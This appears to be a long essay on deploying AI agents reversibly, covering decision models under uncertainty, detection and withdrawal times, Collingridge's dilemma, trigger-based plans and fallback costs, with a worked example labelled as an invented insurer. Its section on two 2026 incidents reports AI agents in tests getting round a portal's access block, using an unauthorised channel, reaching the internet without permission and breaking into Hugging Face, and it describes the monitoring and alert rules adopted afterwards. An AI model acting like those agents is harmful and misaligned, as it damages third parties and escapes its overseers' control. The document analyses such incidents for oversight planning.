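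For AI agents, both are right about some harms. An insurer can learn from a court case elsewhere that an automated refusal was unlawful, but it can't learn from others how its own fraud team will come to depend on the agent's labels. Organisations also often discover how disruptive it is to withdraw a system by withdrawing it. OpenAI, for example, found out how much some customers relied on GPT-4o when it removed the model.

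When one firm deploys an agent, other firms can wait and learn from the results. If ten insurers are considering similar agents, each would like the other nine to go first and publish their mistakes, but if they all wait, nobody learns. An insurer that can withdraw its agent cheaply has less to lose by going first, so reversibility may benefit competitors that didn't pay for it.

### Speed limits when nobody can scale back

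A company may adopt AI too fast because other people suffer part of the harm. Suppose a firm in Gans's model receives all of the benefit but bears only half of the damage, so its *d* is 2 instead of 4. It would adopt AI fully and reversibly at any *μ* up to about 66%, while the limit for society is 39%. At a *μ* of 50%, the firm's expected gain is 0.45, while society's expected loss is 0.55.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should treat a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology, through development or deployment, and can never scale it back. People learn about the technology both from its use and from the passage of time. The firm may know more than the regulator about the dangers. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it gains disproportionately from success or because it doesn't bear all of the harm.

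They find that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date, adjusted as information arrives. For example, a regulator might let agents decide up to 20% of an industry's claims this year, and up to 50% next year if no serious harm appears. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information.

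This cap gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much risk it is willing to take. It stops the firm from going faster than the regulator would. A firm that goes slower may have seen a warning sign or be waiting for more information. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any caution that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society, so the regulator has no reason to make it speed up to the cap.

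Other policies can match this guarantee at first, but only the adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a clear reason to abandon it later. For example, the regulator could set the same cap and also reward the firm for expanding up to it. But it would later do better to cancel the reward, because a firm that would rather stop early may have a good reason.

Slower scaling can give people time to fix a problem as well as learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a dangerous technology can become safe as researchers and lawmakers develop remedies. In their version, this is harder once the technology is in wide use. An insurer could use the delay to build a better check on its agent's labels.

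Their results don't apply directly to a deployment that an organisation can withdraw, because the technology in their model only grows. The comparison with Gans suggests that a regulator could allow faster scaling where withdrawal is possible. But the regulator would need evidence that withdrawal would work, since companies would then have a reason to exaggerate how easily they could withdraw.

In 2023 a group of prominent figures called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude with hindsight that the call seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by mid-2026 and people had learned a great deal from scaling. This outcome is weak evidence about whether continuing was a good bet, since a bad bet can still turn out well. In Gans's example with *μ* at 50%, full adoption loses money on average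 but turns out well half the time.

### Choosing without a prior probability

All of these results depend on *μ*, the initial probability of harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee holds whatever the firm knows, but the regulator needs its own *μ* to set the limit. Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers may not have a *μ* or may not agree on one.

In Gans's model, if reversibility is free, reversible adoption is never worse than permanent adoption, whatever the probability that AI is harmful. If AI is safe, full adoption is worth 1.9 over the two periods whether or not it can be reversed. If AI is harmful, full adoption loses 3 when it is reversible and 5.7 when it is permanent.

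Keeping the ability to go back usually means giving up some payoff. Suppose the planner must give up 0.3, and the advisers' estimates of *μ* range from 5% to 50%. The planner could compare the plans' regrets, as the insurer did with its claims plans, but using average payoffs at each *μ*. Under the half-scale plan in the table, the planner adopts AI permanently for half of its uses and extends it to the rest if no harm appears.

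| Plan | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption, reversible | 0.17 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Full adoption, permanent | 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Half-scale start, permanent | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Stay out | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 |

Reversible adoption is the best plan at only one of the four probabilities, but it has the smallest maximum regret. Its maximum regret remains the smallest until reversibility costs more than about 0.51.

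The planner still has to judge probabilities, because somebody must decide which values of *μ* to include. If one adviser insists on including 70%, reversible adoption has a regret of 1.83 there, and staying out becomes the plan with the smallest maximum regret. The switch happens once the range extends past about 64%, so an adviser who wanted to block AI could do so just by arguing for a wider range.

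If the planner can't rule out any value of *μ*, only the two extremes matter, where AI is certainly safe or certainly harmful. Leaving aside the cost of reversibility, full reversible adoption then has a maximum regret of 3, the loss before the planner stops. Staying out has a maximum regret of 1.9, the benefit forgone if AI is safe, so it is now the most cautious of the four plans by this measure. Reversible adoption would do better than staying out only if *d* − *b* were less than (1 + *δ*)*b*, that is, if a harmful technology lost less before the planner stopped it than a safe one earned over both periods.

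The OECD notes that even when nobody knows the probabilities, waiting may reveal something about them. If the advisers' range narrowed from 5–70% to 5–40% after a year of other companies' experience, the planner could adopt AI reversibly with a maximum regret of 0.36.

A planner can also act on the size of the loss without knowing its probability. If someone discovered the harm halfway through the first period and stopped at once, reversible adoption would lose 1.5 instead of 3. That is less than the 1.9 the planner would forgo by staying out, so the regret rule would favour adopting AI even if the planner knew nothing about the odds. An insurer in the same position could estimate how much its agent might cost in a week and how many weeks would pass before anyone switched it off.

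## Noticing harm and acting in time

How long a harmful agent keeps running depends on how quickly people detect the harm, decide to act and withdraw the agent. Being able to go back helps only if all of this happens while the harm is still repairable:

time to detect + time to decide + time to withdraw < time until the harm cannot be repaired

An agent can do harm for some time before anyone notices, and reversible design mostly shortens the time it takes to withdraw the agent after that. Once an insurer with no trained clerks notices that its labelling agent is faulty, it may have to keep the agent running for five months while it hires some. An insurer with a practised team could stop using the agent within two weeks of noticing the fault.

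### A fast failure and a slow one

Suppose an agent that tidies the insurer's records misreads an instruction and starts deleting open claims at 1,000 a minute (all the insurer's figures are again invented). A clerk notices after 20 minutes and takes 15 more to reach a manager who can stop the agent. An engineer then takes another five to revoke its access. By then the agent has deleted 40,000 claims.

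If the database erases records permanently, no off switch is fast enough. Even if the clerk had noticed within a minute, the insurer would have lost 21,000 claims. But if the database keeps deleted records for 30 days where the agent can't touch them, 40 minutes is fast enough. Limiting the agent to 100 deletions an hour would also cap the loss at 100 claims. For fast failures, extending the deadline or slowing the agent down is usually better than training people to react faster.

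A slow failure needs a different remedy. Suppose the labelling agent marks too many honest claims from one district as suspicious, so the insurer wrongly refuses 40 a month. Claimants have six months to appeal. Nobody spots the pattern for a year, managers discuss it for two months, and withdrawing the agent takes another five.

| Improvement | Detect (months) | Decide | Withdraw | Total | Wrongly refused | Too late to appeal |
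|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 | 5 | 19 | 760 | 520 |
| Faster withdrawal | 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 580 | 340 |
| Faster detection | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 400 | 160 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 220 | 0 |

Meeting the condition takes both improvements, and even then the insurer has only two weeks to contact the people it refused first. If the insurer could afford only one, faster detection would help more people. The insurer could also accept late appeals, but a late payment won't fully compensate a family that has already sold its car to pay for repairs.

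Detecting the problem within three months shouldn't be hard. If the district sends 2,000 claims a month and the insurer normally refuses 200 of them, it is now refusing 240. Chance alone would produce that many refusals in only about one month in 500. The insurer has 25 districts of this size, so it should expect a false alarm in one of them roughly every 20 months, which is tolerable. More refusals could also mean more fraud, so somebody would have to reread a sample of the refused claims. The harm takes a year to surface because nobody has the job of comparing districts.

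### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

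The labelling agent is a small example of the same pattern. It was easy to remove in its first week, when nobody had seen it go wrong. The insurer didn't have enough evidence to judge it until two years later, and by then it was hard to remove.

Collingridge argued that decision-makers should expect to be wrong and favour technologies whose faults they can find and correct, even after wide adoption. He did not conclude that control is hopeless or that people need better forecasts. Decision-makers should therefore prefer options that are easy to monitor, quick to change and limited in the harm they do when they fail. This advice is similar to deploying agents reversibly, but it puts as much weight on looking for mistakes as on being able to undo them.

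*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews Collingridge's work in light of later concerns about accountability and public involvement. It finds that researchers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma much more than they engage with his arguments. Accountability matters for agents because the organisation that can correct a technology may not be the one it harms. The insurer could withdraw its agent in two weeks, but a claimant in the affected district can't make it do so and probably doesn't know that the neighbours' claims have failed too.

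*Collingridge dilemma*, a reference page from the German bioethics centre DRZE, lists a 2010 article by Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt as a more recent defence of Collingridge's approach. Liebert and Schmidt argue that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power that don't always hold, and that Collingridge's ideas offer a way past it.

The assumption about knowledge is too strong for some harms from agents. Anyone who gives an agent permission to delete records can foresee a mass deletion and prepare for it on the first day. The dilemma is more serious for harms that an organisation can discover only by using the agent, such as its fraud team's growing dependence on the agent's labels.

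### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long each interval can be. In June 2026, as part of an internal test, the company asked an agent to research medical spending. A statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked the agent from some information, and the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

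| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breached the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI had recorded the breach internally | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| Agency staff began to assess the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The agency confirmed the weakness | September 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learned of the breach | About September 19 | 92 |

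The Hugging Face incident described below led OpenAI to review billions of past agent runs, which is how it found the breach. Without that incident, the breach might have stayed hidden for much longer. The government had missed it too, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

After finding the breach, OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the Australians. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed an inbox meant for public tip-offs, where the message sat for a day and a half.

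As far as is known, the delay did little damage. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". But the portal's operators spent nearly three months unaware of a weakness that somebody else could have found. When one organisation's agent harms another, any delay in telling the victim also delays repairs, unless the victim discovers the problem itself.

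Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did discover on its own that it had been hacked. OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to exploit security flaws, with many of the usual safeguards off. The agents in these tests communicated through an unauthorised channel, reached the internet without permission and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed the channel and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the channel. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security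 team repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the channel that the other team had seen in May.

The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the agents went from their first foothold to broad administrative access in under 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after an alert about activity in its own systems, and linked its agents to the break-in the next day. The intrusion had ended six days before OpenAI began stopping the tests, so stopping them did not help end it.

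Withdrawing the model also took time. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down another version from the same family that it had initially missed. Although OpenAI had built the model and ran it on its own systems, it needed ten days from the alert to find everything it had to shut down.

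The decision was the weakest step here. Stopping the tests on June 27 would have left two weeks to spare. OpenAI says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, though this is easier to see in hindsight, because the staff on call had seen agents exchanging messages, not breaking into another company. Most of what is publicly known about the decisions in May and June comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, examined only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had asked them to study (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

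Two incidents at one company are too few to show how long such delays usually last. Both happened in internal tests, and OpenAI says customers' agents run with more safeguards. A better sample is hard to get because reporting such incidents is mostly voluntary, as a US congressman complains in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Some broader evidence suggests that developers put more effort into monitoring agents than into stopping them, or at least write more about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Records for monitoring were clearly visible in 37, but only six documents made clear at what point somebody could step in, two explained how to recover from a wrong action, and one described how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and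 DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and developers may have controls they don't describe. Still, a detailed log of 760 wrongful refusals is not much use to the claimants if they have no way to appeal.

### Why people with authority wait

People can delay because they misjudge the danger, as the staff on call may have done on June 27. They may also hesitate when they suspect the danger is real.

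One reason is sunk cost, money already spent that no decision can recover. If it is worth paying £0.5 million to withdraw a harmful agent, the £3 million the insurer has already spent building it doesn't change that. But the manager who promised that the £3 million would pay off may be reluctant to withdraw the agent.

In a 1976 experiment, the organisational researcher Barry Staw had business students divide development money between parts of an imaginary company. Students who had earlier chosen a part that then did badly gave it more money than students who had inherited the same bad choice. The stakes were imaginary, so this is only a rough guide to what managers do, but it suggests that the person who sponsored an agent shouldn't be the only one who can stop it.

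Blame can distort the decision even more. Suppose that pausing the agent costs £100,000 and an unchecked fault would cost £2 million. The insurer should pause if the chance of a fault is above 5%. But a manager who pauses the agent needlessly causes a visible backlog and will probably take all the blame. If the agent fails, the manager shares the blame with the supplier, the auditors and whoever approved the project. A manager who expects a tenth of the blame will weigh the fault as if it cost £200,000, and so won't pause until the chance of a fault is above 50%.

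The people who benefit from the agent are also easier to hear than the people it harms. Tens of thousands of customers get quick decisions from the insurer, and the fraud team likes its weekly report. The 40 people wrongly refused each month don't know about one another. ChatGPT users who missed GPT-4o got it back within days because they knew what they had lost and could say so together. Benefits to users are a good reason to keep an agent, but an organisation that listens only to complaints about withdrawing it will overestimate those benefits.

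Withdrawal is still possible, as the many rollbacks in Sinch's survey show. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that after the Hugging Face incident, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI accepted this disruption after a public failure. Getting people to act on an ambiguous warning is harder, when they can't yet show that the disruption is justified.

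### Deciding in advance

Adaptive pathways let planners make some of these decisions before anyone has a reason to avoid them. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out the method in 2013, using the example of water management in the Netherlands. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) describes its main ingredients as initial actions, long-term options and signals for adaptation. Planners choose a first action, work out what conditions would make it inadequate, and prepare the next step. They then monitor signposts, measurements that show whether those conditions are approaching. A trigger is the signpost value at which the next step begins.

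A trigger has to leave enough time for the action it prompts. Suppose a town's sea wall can cope with a 50 cm rise in sea level, a new barrier takes ten years to build, and the sea rises by at most 1 cm a year. The town should start building once the sea has risen by 40 cm. If it waits for 50 cm, it will have ten years of inadequate protection.

The insurer can set a trigger for wrong labels in the same way. Now 0.4% of claims get through with a wrong label, and the insurer won't accept more than 1%. It thinks the rate could worsen by 0.1 percentage points a month. It needs a month to collect a sample and allows two more to check the result and move work back to clerks. The trigger should therefore be 0.7%, or 14 wrong labels in a monthly sample of 2,000 claims.

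The initial action in the plan below is to let the agent label all 50,000 claims a month while a small team of clerks stays in practice. The insurer and the people are fictional, but a real plan should name actual people.

| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared next step | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the agent deletes | 100 in an hour | The system blocks further deletions, and an engineer investigates | Owen Hughes, duty engineer, within 30 minutes |
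| The agent's model | Any change of version | Clerks take over until the new version passes a test on old claims | Owen Hughes, the same day |
| Wrong labels that get through | 14 in a monthly sample of 2,000 | Move half of the claims back to clerks | Asha Patel, head of claims, within a week of the result |
| Refusals in any district | 20% above normal for a month | Reread 100 refusals, and give the district to clerks if 10 or more are wrong | Mary Cole, head of complaints, within two weeks |
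| Clerks' speed in the quarterly rehearsal | Below 100 claims a day each | Train more clerks | Asha Patel, within a month |
| Estimated walk-back cost | £0.5 million | Let no more systems use the labels | Daniel Price, finance director, the same day |

Each person needs a deputy and the authority to act without asking anyone else. Turning the agent back on should require separate approval. The plan should also include a condition for giving the agent more authority. For example, if six months pass without a problem, the insurer might let the agent approve claims under £200.

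A written trigger makes blame less of a problem. If Patel moves work back to clerks after 14 errors, she is following a plan her directors approved, and if she doesn't, she has to explain why. The directors also agreed to the number before they knew whose project it would embarrass.

OpenAI now has a similar rule for its most serious alerts. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. The teams on call then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas on June 27 the evaluation continued. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

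An hour is short compared with the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before that break-in. But it made this estimate after studying the incident, and the monitors may do less well against other kinds of misconduct. The rule also depends on someone being awake to respond. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day.

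Triggers produce false alarms. If the true rate of wrong labels stays at 0.4%, the insurer's monthly sample will still contain 14 or more errors about 3% of the time, or once every two and a half years. If the true rate is 1%, a sample will reach the trigger about 93% of the time. At 0.7%, it will do so only about half the time, so the insurer might lose a month or two of its safety margin. A larger sample would be more reliable, but each check costs £2 and the present sample already costs £48,000 a year. Making the first response mild is cheaper. Moving half the claims back to clerks for a month would be a more tolerable response to a false alarm than shutting down the whole service, which would be too drastic.

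Schlumberger and colleagues note that decision-makers have been slow to adopt methods for planning under deep uncertainty. Even an organisation that writes a good plan may weaken it later. If the sample contains 15 errors in a busy month, somebody will suggest that the trigger should have been 20. The insurer could require anyone changing a trigger to do so before seeing that month's figures, and with the agreement of someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the agent.

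The plan also covers only the harms that people anticipated. A signpost for refusals won't reveal that the agent has started giving some claimants' addresses to the wrong repair firm. The insurer could ask someone outside the claims department to read 50 randomly chosen complaints in full each month and ring 20 customers who haven't complained. These checks have no trigger value, because nobody knows in advance what they will find, but the person doing them should be able to suspend the agent for a day while someone investigates.

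## When deep integration is the better choice

Under its plan, the insurer lets no more systems use the agent's labels once the estimated walk-back cost reaches £0.5 million. This keeps withdrawal cheap, but it may also halt integration just as the agent starts to bring benefits, because the systems that depend most on an agent are often the ones that gain most from it. There is a good case for building some agents deeply into an organisation and accepting that they will be hard to remove.

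### Rebuilding the factory

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. Many early electric factories replaced the engine with one large motor and changed little else. The larger gains came when firms installed smaller motors, which let them arrange the machines to suit the work. The change took decades, partly because rebuilding a plant was so expensive. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace a marked acceleration in US manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory.

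*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used the history of electricity to help explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex agent written mostly by OpenAI staff, applies the same history to agents. A factory manager who compared one big electric motor with one steam engine might have seen little reason to switch. An insurer that adds an agent to its old process and changes nothing else could underestimate agents in the same way.

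Complementary investment is spending on the new processes, products and skills that a technology needs before it brings benefits. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how it distorts productivity figures. The hours staff spend redesigning their work count as an input, but national accounts often miss the value of the better process they create. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the new process raises output. The paper's estimate of US productivity at the end of 2017, which adjusts for the complementary investment that goes with computer hardware and software, is 15.9% above the official level.

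A company can also suffer a real dip. In the invented figures below, adding an agent to the insurer's existing process gains £0.3 million a year. Rebuilding the process, so that the agent also orders repairs and pays simple claims the same day, costs £2 million and loses another £0.5 million through disruption in the first year. After that it gains £1.5 million a year.

| End of year | Running total, agent added to old process (£ million) | Running total, process rebuilt (£ million) |
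|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

An insurer that judged the two designs by their totals after three years would choose the wrong one.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a dip of this kind in US factories, using large surveys for 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were initially less productive, but the early adopters that survived grew faster on average in later years. The data predate today's agents. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, with the largest gains among the most successful firms.

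These results support redesigning the work, but they don't show that a company should make the new design hard to leave. The startups had few established processes to lose, and they got ideas from the experiment without committing to a supplier. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the productivity loss at older plants to dropping management practices that had worked. Some of those plants might have done better if they had kept more of their old practices.

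Electric factories also became more composable. When each machine has its own motor, a factory can stop or replace one machine without stopping the others. Returning to steam would still have been very hard. An insurer can likewise rebuild its claims process around agents while keeping each agent replaceable.

Johnston and colleagues also point out that trying a new way of working with agents costs little compared with rebuilding a plant for electricity. The insurer could redesign the process for broken windows alone and see what happens. That only helps if the gains appear on a small scale. If the benefit comes from paying every claim through one system, a trial on broken windows might add cost without showing any benefit.

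### The yearly bill for a fallback

The insurer's reversible design costs an extra £0.4 million over five years, or £80,000 a year, even in years when nothing goes wrong. The £80,000 would pay for five clerks to label claims one day a week, at about £62,000, and leave £18,000 for maintaining their screen.

The money also buys only a partial fallback. Five clerks working full time could label about 600 of the 2,400 claims that arrive each day, so they would have to start with the urgent ones, such as those for flooded homes. Keeping all 20 clerks on standby would cost £600,000 a year in salaries and cancel the saving from replacing them. Some agents do work that no team of people ever did, such as answering every customer in 40 languages at night. For these, the only affordable fallback may be to stop offering the service.

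Approval steps can cost even more than spare staff. If a person paid £30 an hour spends one minute approving each of the insurer's 50,000 monthly decisions, approval costs £300,000 a year. Waiting for approval may also cancel out the agent's speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines this problem at a company that gave its developers a "2x" mandate. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) argues that companies must include the cost of checking when they value a redesigned process, because an apparent gain in one place may be work moved to another.

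Much of this spending is avoidable. If only 1% of decisions are hard to undo and the insurer asks for approval only for those, ten minutes of careful review for each would cost £30,000 a year. The insurer also already spends £48,000 a year checking a monthly sample of 2,000 labels, which the clerks could do as their practice. Five clerks labelling one day a week would get through about 2,600 claims a month, enough to cover the sample if they label random claims without seeing the agent's answers. Somebody would still have to settle disagreements between the clerks and the agent, but the net cost of the fallback could fall from £80,000 to not much more than £32,000.

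This works because people can still judge whether a label is right. Where they can't, practice is harder to justify, and a second agent from another supplier may be a cheaper fallback. But the second agent may fail on the same cases as the first, and the insurer would have to keep testing both.

### When delay is irreversible too

A company that delays deep integration to wait for more evidence or build a fallback can never recover the lost time. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in this sense. If an oil project starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they would otherwise have had it.

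Environmental economists have studied cases in which both acting and waiting have permanent effects. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers pollution that builds up over time. The damage may be permanent, which is a reason to pollute less today. But spending on pollution-control equipment can't be recovered, and it is wasted if the pollution turns out to be harmless, so there is also a reason to buy less equipment. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find no simple rule for balancing the two when uncertainty is small.

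Like the pollution equipment, a fallback is an irreversible expense. An insurer can't recover the money it spends on training clerks and building their screen, even if the agent never fails. Irreversibility therefore doesn't automatically favour the cautious design. Sunstein concludes that the choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and that "wait and learn" makes sense only when very little is lost by waiting.

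In medicine, waiting can lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital is considering an agent that watches patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (the figures are again invented). The agent has an 80% chance of working and saving 20 lives a year, and a 20% chance of distracting nurses with false alarms and causing 30 additional deaths a year. Using it for the next year would save 10 lives on average. If the hospital first spent six months building a perfect fallback, it would lose five of those lives. Delay is better only if the chance that the agent does harm is above 40%.

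This is an argument against waiting more than against reversibility. As in Gans's model, being able to stop can justify starting sooner. If the hospital can withdraw the agent after a bad first year, the harm stops at 30 deaths instead of continuing at 30 a year. But withdrawal can't bring back the patients who died, and Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility covers such losses, which are different in kind and which money can't compensate for. The hospital should start using the agent with whatever fallback it can have on the first day, such as nurses continuing their usual checks, and improve that fallback while the agent runs.

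In cyber defence, a delay of even a few minutes may matter. During the break-in at Hugging Face, a defending agent that needed a manager's approval for every action might have acted too late. The agent's owner could let it disconnect a suspicious computer immediately, because someone can reconnect the computer later, but require approval before it wipes a disk. The agent would be deeply integrated into the network and have wide authority, but only over actions that people can undo.

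### Rivals without a fallback

A company might accept all of this and still worry that its competitors won't keep a fallback. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI improves, firms that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against firms that hand over control, and might become unable to compete. There are early signs that companies can do well with fewer people. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) found that startups built around AI were 25% smaller than other startups in the same industry and cohort, at comparable valuations.

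Valuations reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong. Successful adopters may also have had other advantages. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and productivity, cites evidence that AI adoption is concentrated among large firms that were already productive.

The cost of a fallback is separate from the cost of not redesigning the work, and much smaller. The insurer handles 600,000 claims a year, so an £80,000 fallback costs about 13p a claim. A rival that has rebuilt its process gains £1.2 million a year more than an insurer that only added an agent, or £2 a claim. Not redesigning therefore costs 15 times as much as the fallback. A rebuilt process may need a more elaborate fallback, but even at three times the price it would cost only 40p a claim.

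The objection is much stronger in markets where an early lead lasts. A marketplace that attracts most of the buyers also attracts the sellers, and a competitor that arrives two years later with a safer design may find no customers left. Even there, deep integration is risky. Harvard D3, a business research institute, warns that a firm that commits to a single AI provider too early may be stuck with the wrong one six months or a year later. When Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, a company that could work without it had a chance to win customers from one that couldn't, but only if it was still in business.

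Competition can also leave every firm worse protected without making any of them richer. If all insurers drop their fallbacks and pass on the saving, premiums fall slightly and no insurer gains an advantage. Each insurer might prefer that they all kept their fallbacks, but none wants to be the only one paying for one.

### Commitment as an asset

Staff and partners may be reluctant to commit to an agent that could be withdrawn next month. Suppose the insurer asks a repair company to rebuild its booking software so that the agent can schedule repairs directly. The work costs the repair company £200,000 and saves it £80,000 a year, or £400,000 over five years if the agent stays in place. If there is a 30% chance each year that the insurer withdraws the agent before that year's saving arrives, the expected five-year saving is about £155,000, which is less than the cost, so the repair company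 should refuse. At a 10% chance, the expected saving is about £295,000, and it should agree.

The insurer has made the agent less valuable by keeping it easy to remove. Its staff may reason the same way and put little effort into learning to supervise a system they expect the insurer to drop. Managers may also give up during the first-year dip if leaving is easy. Contractors faced this problem in practice when the Pentagon imposed a ban on Claude that a court might have reversed.

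The insurer can solve much of the problem by promising that repair orders will keep arriving in the same format for five years, whether the old agent, a new one or a clerk creates them. The repair company doesn't need a promise that the agent itself will last. An insurer that can't commit to the format for that long could agree to cover part of the repair company's costs if it changes the format early. The walk-back estimate should include the cost of such an agreement.

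This doesn't work as well when the investment is specific to one model. People who spend months learning which of a model's answers to double-check can't apply all of that knowledge to the next model, and a promise about formats won't protect it.

Maintaining a human fallback also takes commitment. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to take over the work. A young clerk who thinks the practice team will close next year has little reason to become good at labelling claims. The insurer may have to guarantee those jobs for a few years if it wants a useful fallback.

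### How two-way doors close

Reversibility could make organisations too cautious, as discussed above, but it could also make them careless, because it is easy to approve something that anyone can supposedly undo.

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, described two kinds of decision in his 2015 letter to shareholders, in a passage quoted in FS's *Unconventional and Determined* (2024). Some are "one-way doors", which are hard to go back through, so people should decide slowly and consult widely. Most are "two-way doors", and small groups or individuals with good judgment should make those decisions quickly. In the next year's letter, published by Amazon, Bezos asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" His larger concern in the 2015 letter, Retail Week reported, was that big organisations say they like invention but won't put up with the failed experiments it requires.

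This is sensible advice for trying an agent on a few hundred claims, since a company that needed a committee's approval for every small trial would learn slowly. But the rule has people classify a decision when they make it, and a deployment can change afterwards. The labelling agent's walk-back cost grew from £80,000 to £2.5 million without any manager facing a one-way door, because each new connection was easy to undo when an engineer made it. Amazon's later definition requires that going back has few or no ramifications, and the agent no longer meets it.

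The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in a 1966 article, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, using the example of the passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York. Travellers took cars, buses and planes in good weather and relied on the train in bad. Each choice was reasonable, but together they left the railway without enough income, and it stopped running. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn argued that people might not have voted for this result if asked directly.

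The train was Ithaca's fallback, but nobody was paying for it in fair weather. A company can also end up without an adequate fallback, even if every department is careful, because deployments that are reversible individually may not be reversible together. Suppose ten departments each replace ten clerks with an agent. Each department names the same 12 experienced people at head office as its fallback and passes a rehearsal of a day without the agent. If the supplier then suspends the model that all ten agents use, the company needs 100 people but has only 12.

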